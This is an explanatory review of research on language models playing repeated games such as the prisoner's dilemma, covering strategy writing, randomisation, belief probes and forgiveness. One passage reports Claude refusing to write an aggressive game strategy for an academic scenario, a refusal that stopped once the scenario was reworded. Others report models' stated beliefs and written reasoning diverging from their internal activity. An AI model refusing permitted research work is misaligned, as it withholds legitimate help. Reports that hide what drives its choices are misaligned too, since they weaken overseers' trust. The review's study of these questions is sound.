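Both models could write aggressive strategies on request. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent, while its cooperative programs cooperated with each other almost all the time. Its neutral programs played almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Both kinds usually opened by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either can't tell the two dispositions apart or lean towards cooperation because of their training. A simpler explanation is that a neutral request leaves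 a model free to choose any good strategy, and textbooks recommend tit-for-tat.

Claude was worse than GPT-4o at writing aggressive strategies that outscored cooperative ones. With the default prompt, Claude's aggressive programs scored 1.42 points a round against its cooperative programs, which scored 1.41. GPT-4o's aggressive programs scored 2.09 against its cooperative programs, which scored 1.55. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers who could hide their findings. It stopped refusing when the team changed the academic researchers to commercial engineers.

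To see which dispositions would spread, the team simulated populations of twelve players in which high scorers were more likely to be copied. When GPT-4o's three dispositions started in equal numbers, aggressive players took over in 13% to 19% of runs, well below the one-third expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive players took over in 16% to 28% of runs.

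This noise also exposed weaknesses in the cooperative strategies. The table shows the average points per round when two of a model's cooperative programs played each other.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, 10% noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

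With the same noise, two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. Claude's default and refined programs scored lower than tit-for-tat, so they must have responded to accidents more harshly. Claude's programs did much better when it first thought about a real-world situation.

### Following a rule in every round

A program applies its rule without slips, but a model that chooses each move itself has to find the relevant part of the history and apply the rule again every time. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to play like tit-for-tat and compared it with models they had trained. The prompted model roughly followed the instruction in a prisoner's dilemma with moves called A and B, but it did not cooperate robustly in two richer games.

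One of those games shows why the same instruction can become harder to follow. Two players repeatedly divide hats, books and balls, and the value of each item to each player changes from round to round, so copying the opponent's last proposal would make no sense. The model first has to judge whether that proposal was greedy, since a player who claimed all the hats may have valued them ten times as much. It then has to work out what a generous or greedy proposal would be in the new round. In the other game, the players don't know each other's values and exchange messages before proposing, so the model must also decide whether to believe the opponent. The team measured average scores, not the share of moves that broke the rule, so we can't calculate an error rate.

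Even a low error rate would matter in a long game. A model that misapplied tit-for-tat in 2% of rounds would play ten rounds without a mistake about 82% of the time, but 50 rounds only about 36% of the time. Against another tit-for-tat player, a single mistaken defection is enough to start a run of retaliation.

Instructions might also affect play less as the game goes on. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) state in the summary of *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that initial instructions affect early play but that later interactions may override them. They had four OpenAI and Google models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected, and late in the game they removed part of the history from some of the prompts. The results they report don't test the claim about instructions, because they don't compare models with and without instructions.

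Among models that could see the history, cooperation fell from 16.8% in the first 14 rounds to about 9.2% in the last six. But all of these models cooperated in the opening round, and without it the earlier rate is about 10.4%, so most of the decline disappears. A model that obeyed an instruction to play tit-for-tat would also cooperate once and then defect against this opponent. To test whether models follow instructions less closely as a game goes on, researchers would need to give them a definite rule, vary the opponent, and count wrong moves in each round.

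### Describing a character

A prompt can also describe a person and leave the model to work out how that person would play. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 such personas for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*. One, Lúcia, still trusts people although clients have cheated her. Another, João, is unemployed and in debt and puts himself first. The game has the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with "split" for cooperating and "steal" for defecting.

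Four small, openly available models played every character in 15-round games against GPT-4.1 mini. They played at two settings for how much their replies vary, for a total of 160 games, and the players talked in Portuguese before each move. Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds. Ministral 3 3B and Phi-4 14B split in every round of most of their games, so many of their characters played alike. The two Gemma models varied more.

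Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most, and the "analytical" group exploited the opponent most. That group had only two characters, one of whom loves risk and prefers high rewards to safety. The team reports no games without a character, so we can't separate the effect of the descriptions from the models' default play. The opponent, GPT-4.1 mini, had no fixed strategy, so some of the differences could come from its play. However, Leon and colleagues cite an experiment by Sakai and colleagues (2026) in which prompts for an agreeable personality led GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate.

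We can't calculate an error rate for characters, because a description such as João's doesn't determine the right move. Leon and colleagues instead matched each game to a named strategy using fixed cut-offs, which can mislabel players. A tit-for-tat player whose opponent never steals gets the label "always split". The label "generous tit-for-tat" requires a player to steal in response to at least 70% of the opponent's steals. A player who forgives one time in three retaliates 67% of the time on average, so would often miss the label.

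Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, identified strategies with classifiers instead of cut-offs. They generated games from known strategies, some with a 5% rate of accidental moves, and trained classifiers to recognise the strategy behind each game. They then applied the best classifier to games played by language models. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a model told to follow a rule is doing so.

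### Learning from examples

There is little evidence on whether a language model can pick up a named strategy from sample games in its prompt. *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998) trained a small neural network on an opponent's moves. The network perfectly learned tit-for-tat and a version that defects only after two defections in a row, but it learned a random mixture of the two imperfectly. However, the network learned by changing its internal connections, which a language model does not do when it reads examples in a prompt.

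Any such test would also need examples that show what the player does after each of the four possible outcomes, because several strategies produce the same record of unbroken cooperation.

Strategies that involve chance take many more examples to identify. A player that forgives one time in three has about a 13% chance of retaliating all of the first five times it is exploited, just as tit-for-tat would. An observer would need to see the player exploited more than 100 times to tell a forgiveness rate of one in three from one in four with reasonable confidence.

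### Why some rules are harder to follow

Strategies differ in how much a player has to look up or calculate before each move. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses 13 rules, coded as programs, as opponents for its models. Six of them make different demands on a player:

| Rule | What the player needs to know |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The opponent's last move |
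| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both players' last moves |
| Grim trigger | Whether the opponent has ever defected |
| Soft majority (cooperate if the opponent has cooperated more than half the time) | How often the opponent has cooperated and how many rounds have passed |
| Gradual (punish with longer and longer runs of defection) | How long the next punishment should be, and how much of the current one is left |
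| Generous tit-for-tat | The opponent's last move and, after a defection, the result of a random draw |

A soft-majority player has to count how often its opponent cooperates, and a small error can reverse the player's move. If the opponent has cooperated in 10 of 19 rounds, the player should cooperate, but if it counts only 9, it will defect. Running totals in the prompt helped Llama 2 with its scores, so supplying the count might make soft majority easier too.

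A written rule can also leave gaps. The one-line definition of soft majority doesn't tell a player what to do in round one, when there are no earlier moves to count. A program has to specify that first move, but a model playing from the written rule may choose it differently in each game.

Generous tit-for-tat poses a different problem because it leaves some moves to chance. A player can know the whole history and still not know which move to make.

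### Can models choose at random?

Yang and Zhang (2025) found in *Failure to Mix* that language models can't choose an option a set fraction of the time when told to. They asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to answer "1" 45% of the time, it did so in 2% of its replies. All eight models they tested nearly always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely, even if only slightly. Turning up the setting that makes Gemini's replies more varied had almost no effect.

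In a practical problem about sorting genetic data, all five models tested correctly worked out that they should choose option A 40% of the time, but then almost never chose it. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one correct answer discourages models from varying their choices. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) is consistent with this, finding that models are better at choosing randomly before they receive the further training that makes them useful assistants.

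When Yang and Zhang asked for several answers in one reply, the overall share came closer to the target because the models adjusted later answers to balance earlier ones. But the results were too regular. With a target of 15% "1"s and ten answers per reply, most models gave exactly one "1" in most replies, although random draws would often give none, two or three.

Newer models also struggle to make random choices with stated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on nine probabilities from 1% to 99%, including one-third. He collected 120 replies per probability from these three models and 480 from each of three openly available ones. None of the six was reliable unaided. Showing the models their past choices did not solve the problem, but giving them a random-number tool brought them much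 closer to the stated probabilities.

A model's average can also match the best strategy when its choices aren't random at all. In one of Foster's games, the best strategy was to choose each of two options half the time. Gemma 4 31B, which could reason before answering, chose the option listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had switched the order in half the prompts, so each option was still chosen 50% of the time. Similarly, *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models simulated a nearly fair coin when asked in one language but strongly favoured one side in another.

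Models also have trouble choosing the right probability. Foster had them play matching pennies, in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. He made one of the matching player's winning choices worth four times as much as the other. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each option half the time, because otherwise the opponent could predict the choice. When they could reason first, all six models chose the option with the bigger prize at least 95% of the time. People make the same mistake about as often. Most of the models remained exploitable even with the random-number tool.

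### Forgiving one time in three

With the usual payoffs, Molander's formula gives one in three as the right rate of forgiveness. An experimenter could tell a model to play tit-for-tat but to cooperate one time in three after the other player defects. A model that always picks the likelier option, as those in Yang and Zhang's experiment did, would respond to every defection by defecting, so it would play ordinary tit-for-tat while describing itself as generous.

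To see the difference, suppose Ann and Ben both follow this instruction and Ann defects by mistake. If they really forgive one time in three, they retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives and cooperation resumes. In each round of one-sided defection, the pair earns 5 points instead of 6, so they lose about three points in total, including the one lost in the round of the accident. If neither ever forgives, they lose a point in every round until another accident. With a 10% chance of error on each move, two players who forgive at the right rate average 2.74 points a round over a long game, compared with 2.25 if they never forgive.

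A model that tried to balance its past choices might instead forgive every third defection and punish the rest. This gives the right rate, but the opponent can predict it. The opponent gains two points from a forgiven defection and loses a net one point from a punished one, so it gains nothing over a full cycle of three. But if accidental defections have already drawn the two punishments, the opponent knows that the model will forgive the next one. If the model chose truly at random at the same rate, no single defection would have a positive expected gain.

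The model can avoid both problems by getting its randomness from elsewhere. After each defection, it could use a tool to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperate if the number is below one-third. An experimenter could also put a new random number in every prompt, or have the model write the strategy as a program that makes the draw. Yang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right frequencies when asked to use code, though they did not publish the data. Foster's results support using a random-number tool, but he tested stated probabilities in a task with no opponent. It is still unclear whether a model would use the tool after every defection in a long game.

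## Can models work out what an opponent is doing and respond well?

Models can often work out a simple opponent's strategy, but they don't reliably choose the best reply to it. To respond well, a player has to look at the opponent's past moves, form a belief about the opponent's strategy, and pick the move that does best against it. We can't tell from a bad move which of these steps went wrong, so researchers have tried to measure a model's belief separately from its move, either by asking the model or by examining its internal activity as it decides.

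### Reading a belief from internal activity

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did both with three models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. They chose openly available models because outsiders can't see the internal activity of closed ones.

In their main test, a model gets the payoffs of a two-player game with moves A and B and a record of up to 30 rounds, then chooses the next move. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from the record. The payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10, so only about one in 144 of these games is a prisoner's dilemma. The team also used a three-player poker game and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide this.

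As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the chance that the opponent will play A. Sobotka and colleagues generated 4,000 of the two-player games with known opponent strategies, and used most of them to find the weights that made the probe's estimates as accurate as possible. They took the numbers from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The probe's estimate is called a decoded belief. To get a stated belief, they asked the model in words to estimate the same probability.

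| Game | What the model has to infer | Games used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player game with a record of play | The opponent's chance of playing each move | 800 |
| Two-player game before the first round | The Nash equilibrium | 800 |
| Poker | An opponent's hidden card | 400 |
| The Chameleon | Who doesn't know the word | 230 |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | 230 |

Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in every case except the secret word. The team couldn't train an ordinary probe for that case and used a cruder method instead.

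A probe might do the reasoning itself, using past moves that the model has only stored. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of formula directly on the information in the prompt, including past moves and payoffs, and comparing it with the probe on Llama. The formula did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or at telling which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did much better at both, so Llama must have done some of the reasoning. But the formula was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's chance of playing A, which requires little more than counting. We therefore can't tell from this check whether Llama or the probe did the counting.

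### Why decoded beliefs beat stated ones

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models hold information that they don't faithfully report. This is plausible, since other research has found that models' explanations can differ from the computation behind their answers. However, the comparison favours the probe, because the team trained it on correct answers and gave the models no such training.

Suppose an opponent has played A in both rounds so far. The best estimate of its chance of playing A next is 75%, because in these games every chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start. A model might instead answer that the opponent always plays A. A probe can learn the more cautious estimate from thousands of games, but the model's prompt leaves out how the experimenters chose the opponents. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe having learned how confident to be.

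When asked for their beliefs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, gave much more accurate answers than the other models in almost every test. This narrows the gap between stated and decoded beliefs, but the team couldn't decode beliefs from these closed models, so we don't know whether a gap remains.

### How beliefs go wrong over a long game

A player estimating an opponent's fixed strategy should give every past round equal weight, but Llama's internal activity at round 15 did not represent all the earlier rounds equally. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves from this activity. The first and latest moves were easiest to recover, while those from the middle rounds took much more training. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, defecting in the middle and cooperating again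 near the end, but they did not test it. They also measured how easily a probe could recover each move, not how much the move affected the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy, so it is unclear how much accuracy a model loses by favouring the first and latest rounds.

There is stronger evidence that models learn too little from later moves. In one test, the prompt states that the opponent is one of two types. For example, the first might play A 28% of the time and the second 63%. The second type is then 2.25 times as likely to play A (0.63/0.28), so each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 2.25. Starting from even odds, one A should raise the chance of the second type to 69%, and three in a row to 92%. Under Bayes' rule, an A in round 15 should multiply the odds by the same amount as an A in round one.

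Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but too little in later ones. Across the three models, the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones fell below half its initial value by round 10. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than decoded ones from the start. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got worse as the game went on, but more slowly.

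The models' beliefs were also less accurate when the opponent's type was harder to work out. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time when the prompt gave each type's chance of playing A. Accuracy fell below 65% when those chances differed between "red" and "blue" rounds. In the hardest version, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to calculate how each would play. Accuracy was no better in this version, and for some models was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

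Yet the larger models chose their moves best in this hardest version. Llama picked the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, both more often than when the prompt described how each type played. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without first working out the opponent's type.

### The gap between belief and action

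Once you have an estimate of the opponent's strategy, choosing a move in these two-player games takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the opponent plays A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and your move B earns 9.6 points against A and 7.9 against B. Then B is worth 0.7 × 9.6 + 0.3 × 7.9, or about 9.1 points on average. You do the same for A and pick the move with the higher average.

Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 games, using each model's decoded belief, and compared the result with the model's own play. In about 95% of the games, acting optimally on the decoded belief would have earned more. That figure includes very small gains, since a model that already chose the better move 99% of the time would still gain by always choosing it, so the size of the gains is more informative. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Llama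 scored 34 but would have scored about 97 if it had acted optimally on its decoded belief.

For the belief used in this result, simple counting works nearly as well as a probe, so the decoded belief may be little more than a stored count. But a count would have been enough to choose well, and the models mostly failed to use it. They also earned less than they would have by acting on their stated beliefs, a comparison that doesn't involve a probe.

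One cause is a preference for particular letters. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best move, but was much less decisive when B was best. It still favoured A when the prompt listed B first, so the letter mattered more than its position. Adding the decoded belief to the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' moves considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

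The team also added numbers to the models' internal activity to push the decoded belief towards a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of 300 two-player games, the model's choices moved closer to how it played against an opponent who really used that strategy. Chance would give 50%, so the decoded belief influences the move, but only weakly.

Some of the gap between the models' play and the best reply could be reasonable caution, though caution can't explain the preference for the letter A. The prompt told models that players may adapt their strategies, although the opponent's strategy was fixed. A model that took this into account might avoid a move with a high immediate payoff that could provoke the opponent later. The calculation of the best reply ignores this possibility.

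The gap is also smaller in a newer model. In 8.5% of 300 two-move games, GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its own stated belief. The figure rose to 28.1% in games with three moves. The team did not report this comparison for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, though both mostly lacked the letter bias. The 95% figure therefore applies to three open models that answered in the prompt's required format without written reasoning, and it may not hold for current models.

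### Following a belief through written reasoning

The opponents in those games ignored what the model did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best reply often depends on how the opponent will react, so the model has more to work out. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) followed this reasoning sentence by sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model from 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers.

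The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random play, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round, but did not name the game or the opponent's strategy.

To track the model's belief, the researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence and asked it a multiple-choice question about which of the five strategies the opponent was using. They asked separately whether it would cooperate or defect, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The table compares its answers before and after it reasoned.

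| Opponent | Opponent correctly identified: before | After | Chance of choosing the best move: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped most against the player who always cooperated. The best reply is to defect every time, which earns 5 points a round instead of 3, and the model learned to do so. Its average probability of defecting was 60% in the first ten rounds, 92% in the next ten and 98% in the last ten. Over the same periods, the probability it assigned to the opponent always cooperating rose from 65% to 98% and then to 100%. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds, defected in the eighth and never cooperated again.

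Mutual cooperation doesn't reveal an opponent's strategy, so the model has to defect at least once to identify it. Defecting is harmless against a player who always cooperates, but it ends cooperation for good with grim trigger. The 88% for grim trigger in the table is therefore misleading, because it mostly reflects correct responses to punishment that the model had brought on by playing badly. Its probability of defecting was already 63% in the first ten rounds, and defecting is the best move once grim trigger has begun to punish.

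### Mistaking tit-for-tat for constant defection

Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's moves worse. With a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points and constant defection about 7.3. But the model's probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in later ones. Meanwhile, the probability it assigned to facing tit-for-tat fell from 56% to 43%, and it increasingly misidentified the opponent as one that always defects. The same kind of error could lead a model to treat an accidental defection as hostility.

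In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had given the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one example, it was nearly certain of tit-for-tat for about 17 sentences, then noticed one of its own earlier defections in the record and reasoned its way to a wrong answer. However, it is fairly easy to give the right answer at some point when there are only five options and dozens of sentences of reasoning.

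The model may also have lacked the information it needed. If both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat, always defect and a grim trigger that has begun to punish all look the same. The model could still test for tit-for-tat by cooperating once, defecting in the next round and watching whether the opponent cooperates in that round. The test loses one point if the opponent never cooperates again. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, testing and then cooperating earns about 3.6 points more on average than continuing to defect. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 22%. The model's average estimate of that chance in the last ten rounds was 43%, though this average combines games where the estimate was near 100% with games where the model had ruled out tit-for-tat.

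Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move. Its belief stopped changing about 29% of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector and at 88% against tit-for-tat, while its choice of move settled at about 98%. This order doesn't prove that beliefs guide moves, though it is consistent with that idea, because a model that always discusses the opponent first and chooses last would show the same pattern. The researchers also found that removing some individual sentences about the opponent changed what the model was likely to write later, which is better evidence that the written reasoning matters.

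The model's written reasoning may have left out some of what influenced it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity is leading it towards. In 74% of rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared in the lens but not in the written reasoning. But the lens lists 20 candidate words at every position in a long text, so an occasional appearance is weak evidence that the model was concerned about exploitation.

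### Opponents with a habit

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple test of whether a player can spot a pattern and use it. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models from 2024 and early 2025 play against two programs, in three matches of 50 rounds each, and compared the results with earlier data from people.

The first program's rule is to repeat its move after a win and, after a loss, switch to the move that beats the one it just played. The second program's rule is to repeat its move after a loss and, after a win, switch to the move that its last one beats. Both follow their rule 80% of the time and choose at random after a tie. The table shows wins minus losses, averaged over matches.

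| Player | Against the program that repeats after winning | Against the program that repeats after losing |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |

A player who knew either program's rule could finish a 50-round match with about 30 more wins than losses, and even the best result in the table is far below that. But on average, people beat both programs, while the models beat only the first.

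The models' most common habit explains the difference. After a loss, they tended to choose the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. For example, a model that loses with scissors to rock next plays paper. This beats the first program, which usually plays rock again, but loses to the second, which usually switches to scissors, and the model can keep losing if it repeats the habit. The models kept the same habit against both programs, so their success against the first is not good evidence that they had worked out its rule. People changed their play more. Against the second program, they became more than 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a winning move, which is the right reply to an opponent that repeats its move after losing.

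DeepSeek-R1 and o1 reason at length before answering, but this gave them no clear advantage. Each pairing played only three matches, so the differences between individual models could be luck. All six models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

### When the opponent changes strategy

A model's correct belief about its opponent can become wrong if the opponent changes strategy. Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such a change by switching the opponent from one classical strategy to another midway through a game. When a cooperative opponent became a constant defector, the models' cooperation rate quickly fell by about 20 percentage points, then slowly rose again. When the new opponent mixed cooperation with defection, the rate fluctuated by about five points before settling.

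The team presents the gradual return to cooperation as recovery, and measures how fast players adapt by how many rounds they take to recover. This is a poor measure when the new opponent always defects, because the best reply is to stop cooperating for good, and a player who did so would never count as recovered.

The study also compares models with people, but its reported results are inconsistent. The team writes in the introduction that models adapted more slowly than people, but in the results the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. The team also writes that people cooperated more after the switch, but the figures show 62% for people and 67% for the model. Only ten people reportedly took part, and a checklist at the end of the paper states that the research involved no human subjects.

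The reported payoffs don't add up either. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the model reportedly cooperated 81.4% of the time and earned 4.25. A player can earn at most 3 points in a round when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so at that rate it could average at most 3.37 points a round. The figure must be wrong unless the team measured payoffs in some way it doesn't explain. We can't use this comparison to decide whether models or people adapt faster.

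The overall result of the tournament against 240 classical strategies is also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues report that models did as well as or better than the best classical strategies, with an average advantage of 12.6 wins per round. They don't name the models, define a win or give total points. If a win means outscoring the opponent, the number of wins doesn't measure how well the models played. They also report that the models gained wins more slowly against adaptive strategies, which suggests that such opponents could exploit a pattern in the models' play.

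### Responding to what is at stake

A good reply also depends on how long the game is likely to last and what the players could lose. Zheng and colleagues repeated an earlier human experiment in which players of the prisoner's dilemma knew the chance of another round. With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger player is worthwhile if that chance is at least 54%. The table shows how often players cooperated.

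| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% | 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% | 100% | 9% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% | 99% | 4% |

People cooperated more when the game was likelier to continue. The models' average cooperation rate hardly changed, but individual models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost always and o1 almost never, whatever the chance of another round. Defecting is correct when the game is certain to end after one round, but o1 adjusted no more than Claude did when the chance of another round was 75%. People and the average model both cooperated 38% of the time in that condition, so looking at it alone could lead us to conclude wrongly that they played alike.

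In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found similar rigidity in newer models. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 3,950 six-player games. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool each round. If the pool holds at least 120 units after ten rounds, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses all their remaining units with a stated probability.

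If each player contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, the group meets it and each player keeps the remaining 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units unless the disaster happens. With a 10% risk of disaster, players who contribute nothing keep 36 units on average, so the group does better by not contributing. With a 90% risk, they keep 4 on average, so the group does better by meeting the target. At 50%, both plans leave each player with an average of 20 units.

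When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only reduce their own payoff. The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording did not change this. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

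The researchers also asked the models, outside the game, whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Several answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount in the game. The evidence for this gap between belief and action comes from the models' own answers rather than from a probe.

In another 1,000 games, each game had one model and five programs that followed fixed rules. The model should contribute nothing if the programs never contribute, because the group can't reach the target, or if they always contribute 4, because the group reaches it without the model's help. No model consistently found the best reply, and two kept contributing after the outcome was certain. The prompt showed every past contribution but not the running total, so models had to add up the pool themselves, and some of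 these mistakes may have been arithmetic errors.

Even a fixed habit of paying an equal share can work well if everyone in the group has it, but it leaves no margin for error. When the team put different models in the same group, one player who stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to fail. If that player withholds its final 2 units, the pool ends at 118, which is 2 short of the target. With a 90% risk of disaster, that player then keeps 2.2 units on average instead of 20, and each player who paid in full keeps 2. Groups that had paid more than they needed to could still reach the target.

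## Do models forgive, and why is it hard for them?

Most recent models don't forgive in the strict sense. In the main test by Pal and colleagues, only one of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, ever cooperated right after being exploited. Some older models forgave much more readily. But refusing to forgive isn't necessarily bad play, because forgiveness helps most when a defection might have been an accident. Most experiments neither include nor mention accidents.

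### A partner who defects once

The best-known evidence that a language model can be unforgiving comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other got nothing. The prompt labelled the moves F and J, and GPT-4 was told to reply with a single letter.

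GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then never again. Researchers varied the order of the options, the letters labelling them, and whether the players earned points, dollars or coins. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. Cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and payoffs described in words didn't make GPT-4 more forgiving either.

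However, GPT-4 scored well by refusing to forgive. The payoffs imply the following totals over ten rounds:

| GPT-4's moves | GPT-4's points | Program's points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates once, then always defects (its actual play) | 90 | 10 |
| Cooperates throughout | 72 | 82 |
| Defects only in round two | 74 | 74 |
| Always defects | 95 | 5 |

The program never retaliates, so GPT-4 gains 2 points in every later round by defecting. Akata and colleagues accept that constant defection is also the equilibrium in a game of known length, and that GPT-4's play was bad only for the two players' combined score.

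The researchers then told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and cooperate afterwards. GPT-4 still defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points possible against such a player. Failing to foresee the other player's moves therefore doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 refused to cooperate.

The preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) also describes a version in which GPT-4 was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The idea came from an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in which people forgave more when they knew that others could err. The hint stopped GPT-4 from punishing a single defection for the rest of the game. It still retaliated in round two, right after being exploited, but began cooperating again in round three. Tit-for-tat would have made the same moves, since it copies what the other player did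 in the previous round.

A game with no fixed end would have been a fairer test, because defecting throughout would no longer be the obvious choice. But Pal and colleagues, citing the supplement to Akata's paper, report that GPT-4 defected in every round when told that each round had even a small chance of being the last.

### Older models that forgave too much

Fontana and colleagues (2024) found the opposite problem in two other models. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They varied this probability from 0 to 100% and ran 100 games at each setting. The models saw the last ten rounds and running totals, and were given the goal of scoring as many points as possible in the long run. The models answered most of the team's questions about the rules and the record of play correctly 80% to 100% of the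 time, so misunderstanding the game probably doesn't explain much of their play.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with programs that cooperated up to 40% of the time. Its cooperation rose most steeply when the program cooperated 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with programs that mostly defected, and didn't cooperate fully even with one that never defected. Fontana and colleagues conclude that both models were especially forgiving, and slow to retaliate, when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. (Pal and colleagues' supplement gets this backwards, stating that the models failed to retaliate even against opponents who *cooperated* less than 30% of the time.)

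Llama 3 behaved more like GPT-4. It cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any program that ever defected, but nearly always with one that never did. Of the named strategies, grim trigger best fitted its play at every setting.

The programs in these experiments ignored the models' moves, so constant defection was the best reply, even to a program that defected in 20% of rounds and looked much like a friendly partner who often slips. With the usual payoffs, always defecting against that program earns an average of 4.2 points a round, while always cooperating earns 2.4. Llama 3 and GPT-4 were therefore closer to the best reply than the more forgiving models were. Neither experiment shows how a model would treat a partner who slips by accident but also responds to the model's moves.

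### One accident between two copies

Pal and colleagues obtained recent models' strategies by asking for a move after each possible outcome. From these strategies, we can work out how two copies of the same model would respond if they had been cooperating and one defected by accident. We assume that the game goes on indefinitely and that each copy sees only the previous round.

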